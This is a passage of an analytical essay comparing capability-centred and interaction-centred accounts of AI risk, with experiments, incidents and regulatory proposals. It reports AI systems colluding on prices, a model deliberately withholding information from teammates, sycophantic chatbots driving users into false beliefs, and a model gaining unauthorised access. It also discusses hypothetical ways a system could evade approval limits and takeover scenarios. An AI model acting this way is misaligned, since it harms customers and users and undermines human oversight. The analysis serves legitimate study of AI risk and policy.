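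These results are evidence against the idea that persuasive power simply comes with size. They are much weaker evidence against the capability-centred account, because training a model to persuade also makes it more capable. A company or government that wanted a persuasive system would not have to wait for a larger model.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites another experiment as evidence that the second prediction is already failing. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When the model knew a few personal details about its opponents, it was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time. However, the human debaters were ordinary participants, and people lost nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated the problem of low stakes. They discuss a Google DeepMind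 study in which the costliest requests were ones like giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without persuasion.

An experiment with money at stake comes closer to their prediction. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid participants for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards particular answers. The persuader was either a person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was better than the human persuaders at steering participants towards both right and wrong answers, and the participants it misled earned less.

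This refutes the prediction only if acting against one's own interest includes doing so unknowingly. The participants lost money because they believed the wrong answer was right. Fraud victims make the same kind of mistake, and fraud can be enough to obtain a password or a bank transfer. But the quiz is poor evidence about the different task of persuading an engineer to release a system that the engineer believes is dangerous. The experiment also doesn't quite meet the condition about trained humans, because the human persuaders had a financial incentive but weren't professional negotiators or confidence tricksters.

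The highest-stakes evidence comes from individual tragedies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions several suicides that people have linked to chatbots, including those of a fourteen-year-old and a Belgian man. It also mentions a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with an AI companion. These cases make it plausible that a chatbot can contribute to terrible decisions, but they don't show how often it happens, how much the conversations contributed, or whether a trained person would have had more influence. Researchers can't ethically try to talk people into serious harm, so they will probably have to rely on laboratory experiments with small losses and careful study of what happens outside the laboratory.

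### Turning skill into money

*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a system from the start-up Samaya had predicted company earnings more accurately than analysts 40 times out of 50. If each contest had been a fair coin toss, a result that good would occur about once in 84,000 attempts. But about three quarters of large American companies report earnings above analysts' estimates, partly because companies encourage estimates that they can beat. A system could therefore win a good share of the time just by adding a little to each estimate.

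An accurate forecast also makes money only if it is more accurate than the market price. Harford notes that AI systems predict interest rate decisions about as well as financial markets, but no better. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 60 cents. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 60% has no reason to buy it. If another forecaster knows that the chance is 65%, each contract brings an average profit of 5 cents. But once enough traders use the same forecaster, the price rises to 65 cents and the profit disappears. Everyone then has better forecasts, but nobody has gained power over anyone else.

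The same reasoning applies to other kinds of competition. An AI system's power often comes from its lead over others, including people with their own AI tools. An improvement that reaches every company within weeks shifts the balance much less than one that a single laboratory keeps to itself. The test score is the same in both cases, which is a serious problem for any attempt to infer power from it.

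### Running a shop and doing research

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model searched for suppliers, set prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and gave discounts when customers pressed for them.

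A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better software for tracking costs and stock. Most of the losses stopped. Anthropic's staff could still talk the agents into bad decisions, and nearly got them to agree to a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 American law. At *The Wall Street Journal*, where a similar machine was running, reporters used forged documents to convince the agents that the board had suspended their AI chief executive's powers, and the agents then gave away the machine's stock.

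The models in these trials were much weaker than those of late 2026. The improvement between the phases is still informative because it came from both a better model and better tools, but Anthropic changed both at once, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from intelligence. The forged documents also illustrate a difficulty that is missing from forecasting contests. An AI trying to gain or keep power, like a shopkeeper, would deal with people who may lie to get what they want.

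Research is another task where success is hard to define in advance. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) tested whether agents built on leading models could do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. AI has improved very fast on tasks where a computer or an expert can easily check the answer, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended tasks like research.

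AI can solve famous mathematical problems and still write poor research papers, perhaps because developers can train a system on millions of problems with answers that software can check, but no software can tell whether a research question was worth asking. Gaining power is more like writing a research paper, because a plan to win influence can't be checked against a known answer. However, the test measures whether agents can do the whole job alone. A system that did only the checkable parts could still make the researchers using it much faster, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which will show whether the gap lasts.

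### What differences between people can tell us

Psychologists have much more data on intelligence and success among people. *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (Strenze, 2007) combined studies that measured people's intelligence and recorded how they did later in life. Intelligence had a correlation of about 0.43 with occupational status and about 0.20 with income. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so intelligence accounts for about 18% of the differences in occupational status and only 4% of those in income. Parents' social position predicted success nearly as well.

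Someone might conclude that intelligence brings little money and even less power. But a correlation depends on how much people differ as well as on how much the difference matters. Suppose that income rises by one unit for each unit of ability, and that luck, family and everything else add random variation with standard deviation σ. If ability has standard deviation s, the correlation is

s / √(s² + σ²).

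With s = 1, the correlation is 0.2 when σ² = 24. Now let ability vary ten times as widely and leave everything else the same. The correlation becomes

10 / √(100 + 24) ≈ 0.90.

Each unit of ability improves outcomes by the same amount in both cases. Luck obscures this effect in the first case but not in the second, where the differences in ability are much larger. Ability could therefore correlate only weakly with outcomes among people, yet very strongly in a group that also included much more capable machines.

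The calculation assumes that each extra unit of ability is worth as much as the last, which nobody knows to be true. Some evidence suggests that the returns level off. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests, in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners*. Men with higher wages had higher scores on average, but above about €60,000 a year the scores stopped rising, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. As with the Swedish scores that Barak and Edelman cite, some of the cleverest men may have preferred other careers.

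Powerful people can also use intelligence that isn't their own. Patel observes that physicists do not run the world, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the people who do run it hire physicists. The test score of a president or company director leaves out the intelligence of the advisers and engineers who work for them. The correlation between individuals' test scores and their power could therefore be low even if intelligence were very valuable to whoever directed it. This helps the argument that AI will make some people and organisations much more powerful. Because physicists have mostly remained employees, it gives less support to the claim that AI systems will gain power for themselves.

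### From a good record to authority

An AI could change who holds influence without outperforming the best people. Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. An equally good system that answered immediately, for much less money, could advise every official in a government on every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions compare AI with people on the quality of a single forecast or conversation, so both could be right even if AI supplied nearly all the forecasts and much of the persuasion.

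Cheap persuasion also has limits. Suppose an AI conversation costs 10 cents and wins over one voter in a hundred. Gaining 50,000 votes would take five million conversations and $500,000, which is little for a national campaign. But the campaign would have to find five million voters willing to talk to its chatbot, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part. Its opponents would also be trying to reach the same voters with their own chatbots.

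Accurate advice may be a more reliable route to influence, because people would choose to consult the system. A minister who has seen an AI forecast a hundred events well may start asking it which policy to adopt. Answering that requires knowing what each policy would cause, and the minister might not notice that this differs from forecasting events. Nobody has yet shown that AI is reliable on such causal questions. Harford adds that powerful companies control many of these systems and that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. If a government relies on an adviser to judge which policies are hopeless, the adviser has some power over which ones it tries.

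In that case the minister would have trusted the system because of its skill, but would still have chosen to rely on it. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could gain comparable authority from people determined to refuse it. The shop agents had authority from the start, and the forecasting bots didn't need any.

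## Harm that came from interaction: what experiments and incidents show

Automated systems can also do damage without winning anyone's trust or outwitting anyone. If the interaction-centred account is right, there should be cases where systems of modest intelligence caused harm because of how the parties responded to each other, and where a more capable system would not necessarily have done better.

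### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points and then quickly recovered most of the loss, as MarketWatch reported in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent almost five months reconstructing the crash for the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

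Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's finances and an election in Britain. By 2.42 p.m. the Dow had fallen 3.9%, according to testimony by the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010). Meanwhile, a large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of another share index, the S&P 500. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

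High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon sold them, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the worst 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

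The selling program used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb. When the same contracts changed hands several times, volume rose and the program sold faster, although no new buyers had arrived. At the pace of those 15 seconds, about 220,000 contracts would have changed hands in a full minute. Under its rule, the program would then have sold about 20,000 more contracts in the next minute, over a quarter of the investor's order.

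In those 15 seconds the price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Some individual shares had traded for as little as a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The Dow closed 348 points down.

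It took very little intelligence to cause the crash. A better program for selling would probably have done less damage, since the same investor had once spent more than five hours on a sale of the same size, using methods that also considered price and time. Cleverer programs on the other side of the trades might not have helped, because a high-frequency trader that predicted the crash a second earlier would just have sold sooner.

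The regulators' account may be incomplete, because deliberate manipulation may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. But the manipulation worked by provoking the same kind of automatic reaction.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

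The programs in the crash harmed investors by competing to sell, but programs can also harm customers by not competing enough on price. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists studied simulated firms that set prices using Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and keeps updating its estimate of the long-run reward from each. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, but with enough practice they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again.

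Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them, so it was unclear whether they would collude in real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models, which need no special training. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each could see both firms' prices but only its own sales, and the two had no other contact. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

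Prices again settled above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. When the instructions only repeated the importance of profit, the firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist that owned both. Prices were lower when the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set higher prices. Concern about retaliation was therefore part of the cause, much as in the theory of repeated games. But the theory also predicts that players who care less about the future will cooperate less. When Fish and colleagues told the models that earlier profit was always better than later profit, the average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685. The formula for how much an AI must value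 the future may therefore be a poor guide to how language models behave.

A February 2026 run of the pricing experiment used GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4. If the product costs 1 to make, competition would lead to a price of 1.47 and a monopoly would charge 1.92. The models charged 1.79 on average, about 22% more than customers would have paid under competition. Profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, which is less than GPT-4 achieved with the same instructions. The problem persisted with the more capable model but did not clearly get worse.

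Some competence does seem to help sellers keep prices high. GPT-4 was the only one of five early models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor. Fish and colleagues also cite research in which human managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills were more likely to start price wars, which may leave customers better off.

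The experiments had two sellers and no new competitors, which makes high prices easier to sustain. But several airlines have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. The result also suggests that rules which reward cooperation may not keep people safe, because the two AI systems cooperated at the expense of buyers.

### Do more capable agents share better?

In other settings, people would want AI systems to cooperate. GovSim, a simulation from 2024, has five copies of a language model share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. If the lake holds 100 tonnes and whatever is left each month doubles, up to that limit, five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15 in the first month, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, and taking the usual 10 each the next month empties the lake.

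*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) found that all but the most powerful models of the time exhausted the shared resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes another remedy, telling agents what will happen if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. These early results suggested the agents failed partly because they did not think far enough ahead, so better models might solve the problem.

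Later work has made that less likely. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step cooperated less in public goods games. In a simple version, four players can each pay money into a pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they pay in, so they do best by keeping their money while the others pay. A model that works this out has a reason to stop contributing.

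More memory can also reduce cooperation. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model Llama-4-Scout always cooperated when it could see no earlier rounds. It cooperated 0.2% of the time when it could see one round, 99.3% when it could see three, and never when it could see five. In another game, it almost always cooperated, however many rounds it could see. Behaviour this erratic is hard to explain by intelligence or the rules of the game alone.

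*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed the conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told each of them to maximise the group's total revenue. A team that always asked, shared and submitted immediately would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

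To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues also ran two versions in which software did part of the work. In one, the software sent every necessary request, so the models mainly had to share. In the other, it answered every request, so the models only had to ask and submit. The table shows the results for five of the eight models, as a percentage of what the ideal team would complete.

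| Model | Ordinary game | Software sends requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 could evidently do the tasks, since it completed 95% of them when software supplied the information. But it did far worse than the weaker o3-mini in the ordinary game, and its written reasoning suggests that it deliberately withheld some information. Oddly, o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its team's output fell by two thirds when software sent the requests. Perhaps it received more messages than it could handle. If so, this version of the game measures more than willingness to share.

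Across the eight models, general capability had almost no relationship with the team's results (a correlation of 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction, and all eight date from 2025. A small payment for sharing greatly improved the results of models that had withheld information, while explicit instructions helped those that had struggled with the task. This finding is more useful than the correlation, and it supports the claim that rules can change what equally capable systems do.

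### How people and AI amplify each other's errors

When people and AI systems learn from each other, a small error can grow. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people and asked them whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

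The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. Suppose the faces gave no useful clue at all and 53% of the answers were "sad". A network that guessed "sad" 53% of the time would match the answers in

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50.2%

of cases. One that always said "sad" would match 53%. Training that rewards correct predictions therefore favours the more extreme network. Glickman and Sharot tested this with random answers that had the same slight bias, and the network did choose "sad" every time.

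A new group of people then judged faces and saw the network's answer after each judgement. They had shown no overall bias before this, but by the last block of trials their initial answer was "sad" 61% of the time. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who saw the network's answers.

This harm did not require a powerful system, and a more accurate one would have prevented it. The same network was 96% accurate when trained on correct answers, and in a separate task people's own judgements improved after they worked with an accurate algorithm. Glickman and Sharot ran this feedback loop only once and did not train a second network on the third group's answers, so it is unknown how far the bias would eventually grow.

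Chatbots can produce a similar loop within one conversation by agreeing with whatever the user already thinks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who revises beliefs, such as whether vaccines are safe, exactly as probability theory requires. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and mentions one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and otherwise supports the false view.

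A chatbot that picks a fact at random supports the false view 40% of the time, so the user gradually learns the truth. Now suppose the chatbot mentions only true facts but always picks one that fits the user's opinion, if it can. If the user has just stated the false view, the chance that at least one of the two facts fits is

1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

If the user has just stated the true view, the chatbot supports the false one only when both facts do, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. The user states each view as often as they believe it, so if p is their confidence in the false view, the chance that the next fact supports it is

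0.16 + 0.48p.

This exceeds one half once p is above about 71%. Above that threshold, the conversation tends to push the user further into error, even though every fact is true. Each fact supporting the false view multiplies its odds by 1.5, so a user who starts undecided becomes more than 99% certain of it after seeing 12 more facts for it than against it.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each setting. When the chatbot could invent facts and always flattered the user, half of the simulated users became 99% certain of something false. Allowing only true facts and warning users that the chatbot might flatter them each reduced the rate, but neither removed the effect. Flattery with selected true facts misled warned users more often than flattery with invented ones, probably because it was harder to detect.

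The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, so the model fits isolated people best. A doctor or a friend would supply evidence that does not depend on what the user has just said. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 real cases in which long conversations with chatbots made people very confident in outlandish beliefs. In the logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages described users or their ideas as having grand significance.

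Those logs do not show how common the problem is. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured its frequency in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A Claude model graded each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

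Signs of actual harm, where a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users ended relationships or lost money. The true figure may be higher, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. The automatic grading was also imperfect, and users of other chatbots may behave differently.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower when users sent a message the AI wrote and later regretted it, but above average when users adopted a false belief. Users can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, so a company that trained its models on such ratings could reward the behaviour that misled them.

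A more capable chatbot could make this better or worse, because it would know more facts that might correct a mistaken user and more that might please one. In the rated conversations, the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, a period in which Anthropic released stronger models. The researchers could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, in the users, or in the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

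### The strike on a school in Minab

The harm is much worse when people rely on AI to help choose military targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon investigated, and by July members of Congress were demanding the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 20 September.

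Most public information about the cause therefore comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the unpublished review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a post in a partisan newsletter. The officials said the strike was American and killed at least 123 children. They attributed it to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven, an AI targeting system made by Palantir. The newsletter's headline goes further than the officials did, since they described AI as one of several contributing causes.

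These causes could have worked together. Old images could make a school look like a legitimate target even if the software worked as intended. A person with enough time might still have caught the mistake, but according to Erfan, the military relied on the system for work that used to take human analysts hours. As an illustration, if a system proposed 1,000 targets in 24 hours and a careful check of each took two hours, checking them all in a day would require about 83 analysts working around the clock.

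If the officials are right, the AI contributed to the deaths by producing targets faster than people checked them, which did not require much intelligence. A more capable system might have compared the old images with newer ones and recognised the school. But commanders might also have trusted it more and checked its targets even less, making its rarer mistakes more likely to go unnoticed.

### From limited harm to catastrophe

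These cases are good evidence that interaction can do serious harm without high intelligence, but much weaker evidence that it could cause an existential catastrophe, because people kept control in all of them and could usually stop the harm or absorb it. In 2010 an exchange could see the price collapsing, had the authority to stop trading, and could use earlier prices to decide which trades to cancel. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on its plans to pause trading in individual stocks after extreme price movements. People also detected and ended the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models.

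The Minab strike is different because nobody could reverse the deaths. The US government still controlled its forces and could change how it chose targets, but doing so could only prevent another such strike. Keeping control limits how far a harm can spread but doesn't guarantee that the harm will be small.

Correction is also harder when nobody notices the problem. A price that is 22% too high looks like any other price, and a user who has come to believe something false may give the conversation a positive rating. Because these harms are hard to notice, the pricing experiments and the chatbot studies resemble gradual disempowerment more than the crash does. But they concern single markets and individual beliefs, and nothing in them suggests that people have lost the ability to regulate prices or retrain chatbots.

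A long record of harms that people contained is only modest reassurance. Suppose there have been 1,000 independent incidents and none became a catastrophe. The record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a 0.3% chance of catastrophe in each. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 1,000 incidents would be

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The true rate could also be zero, and the record alone is not enough to tell which possibility is correct. Anyone who warns of catastrophe therefore has to explain why the usual corrections would fail.

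Interaction might be dangerous partly because different institutions come to rely on the same AI. Suppose a dangerous decision has to pass three checks, each of which misses 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, they miss 10% of errors, so three checks are no better than one. This could happen with ordinary systems, and a failure that would otherwise stay within one institution would affect many.

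Greater capability could also defeat the corrections. The trading programs of 2010 did nothing to get around the five-second pause. A program that anticipated the pause and moved its selling to another market would have made the pause less effective, and a more capable program would be better at finding such a workaround.

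## What each account would restrict

If a more capable trading program could get around a market's emergency pause, regulators could stop firms from building such programs, bar them from the market, or prepare the market to recover when the pause fails. AI policymakers have similar options, and the best one depends partly on where the danger comes from.

| Measure | If capability is the main danger | If interaction is the main danger |
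|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability growth | Essential, because no later safeguard holds against a strong enough system | Buys time, but firms can keep handing work to the systems they have |
| Limits on access and authority | Useful until a system can get around them | Central, because they keep people able to step in |
| Stronger institutions and recovery | Useful against limited disasters, useless after a takeover | Central, if the institutions still answer to people |
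| Giving AI systems something to lose | Works only on a system that could lose a conflict | Could make peace pay, but could also speed the loss of human influence |

### Limits on capability growth

MIRI wants the strictest limit, a halt to making AI more capable, because it thinks nobody could correct a misaligned superintelligence. Many people in the industry have asked for less. In July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. OpenAI's response was similarly conditional (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

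AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Tools for checking on rivals matter because they could let each company agree to slow down for as long as the rest did.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown in September. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to a summary by Parekh (2026), in *AI*:

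- **Risk assessment:** companies would assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing:** the government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and further training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do.
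- **A speed limit:** companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Capability thresholds:** a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

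Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per generation of models hopelessly inadequate. If people will lose the ability to stop AI after six more generations, these waits would add only 84 days. Waits of 90 days would add 540 days, or about a year and a half.

The main purpose of the wait is to stop development from accelerating, which adding up the days doesn't show. If a new generation takes 120 days of work, a 90-day wait reduces the number of generations in a year from about three to fewer than two. If AI later cuts the work to 10 days, the same wait reduces the number from 36 to fewer than four, while a 14-day wait still allows about 15. So a long wait has the most effect when progress is fastest. This assumes that little useful work happens during the wait, but a company could keep developing with its older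 models. Each generation could also be a bigger jump than the last.

Häggström's deeper objection is that slowing down is not enough. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car even if driving more slowly feels much safer. Amodei replies that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, which MIRI denies.

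OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limiting AI's level of capability as well as its growth. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), they want shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Their argument centres on capability and doesn't depend on the system having bad goals.

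A capability limit would do less about gradual disempowerment. In the model of a market with AI-run firms, a halt could stop those firms' cost advantage from growing, but their existing advantage would still give them half the market after about 25 periods. The extra time would help only if voters and governments used it to change the rules.

### Who would write the limits

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that smaller firms cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a rival with $100 million would spend half.

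Because Amodei's rules would cover only companies near the frontier, most start-ups would never have to pay to comply with them. But a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders would, so the plan could still protect the leaders from new competition.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the leading companies set the pace. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and a limit that slows everyone equally may keep the leader in front. Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers in October, because it might have made it harder to block a dangerous release. The November proposals are stronger on this point. These are good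 reasons for legislators to write the law themselves, but they don't show that a limit would be a mistake.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December 2026, Congress had three main bills before it and had passed none. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

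Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

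Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. At 120 days per generation, companies would build four more generations of models before most of the rules applied. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three other proposals had no timetable for a vote: Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

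### Limits on what deployed systems may do

A waiting period restricts what a company does with a model without making the model less capable. During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work. People worried about capability support limits of this kind to keep AI from designing its own successors, while those worried about interaction support them so that people keep making the important decisions in AI research.

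The same reasoning applies to the company whose AI system pays its suppliers. Suppose the system takes 5,000 actions a day and a careful check of each takes five minutes. Checking them all would take about 52 people working full time, and they would soon start approving actions without reading them. If only the 2% of actions that are large or hard to reverse need approval, one person can check them in a little over eight hours. So limits on authority have to be selective for people to take them seriously.

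A capable system could get around a simple limit. If payments above $10,000 need approval, it could split a payment of $90,000 into ten payments of $9,000. The company could respond by limiting the daily total, but it would also have to anticipate the next workaround. Supporters of the capability-centred account expect the system to eventually find one that the company didn't anticipate. The intrusion at Hugging Face supports them to some extent, since OpenAI's model obtained access that nobody had given it.

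Supporters of the interaction-centred account worry more that the company will raise the limit itself. Human checks cost money, and a competitor that drops them can charge less. A law requiring every firm to keep the same checks would remove this pressure, at least within one country. It would also preserve some of the staff and knowledge the company would need to run without the system.

Developers could also limit a system's agency from the start, as Bengio and colleagues propose with Scientist AI. But users could add that agency back, so such a design still needs rules about how people use the system.

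### Stronger institutions and the capacity to recover

Kapoor and colleagues think that both supporters and critics of the AI industry pay too little attention to institutions. They sort responses to AI on a two-by-two chart, according to how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow organisational change, that stand between a new capability and its effects.

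Technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove those bottlenecks, is in the top left corner. Kapoor and colleagues attribute it to many chief executives of AI companies and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the growth of AI capabilities because they think little else can keep people safe. People in the bottom right corner want technology to fit existing institutions and often try to limit its adoption. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the top right because they expect AI to be transformative and want institutions to change in response.

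They illustrate the difference with medicine. A determinist may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

The label "determinist" is somewhat unfair to critics such as MIRI, who ask for laws and treaties that would be pointless if technology alone decided the outcome. They claim that institutions must act before superintelligence exists because they couldn't restrain it afterwards. Narayanan (2026) allows for something like this possibility in *What will be left for us to work on?*, which defends the idea of AI as normal technology "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself.

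Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. It means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives examples such as protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures and help for organisations that cannot afford good cyber defences. These measures work no matter who built the AI, which matters because Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. AI companies agree at least in part. Anthropic (2026) called in June for investment that would make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

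The main objection is that resilience assumes people can recover from the failure. An ambulance helps after most car accidents but not after a fall into the Grand Canyon. An AI system that had taken over would also try to prevent recovery, unlike a power grid that fails by accident.

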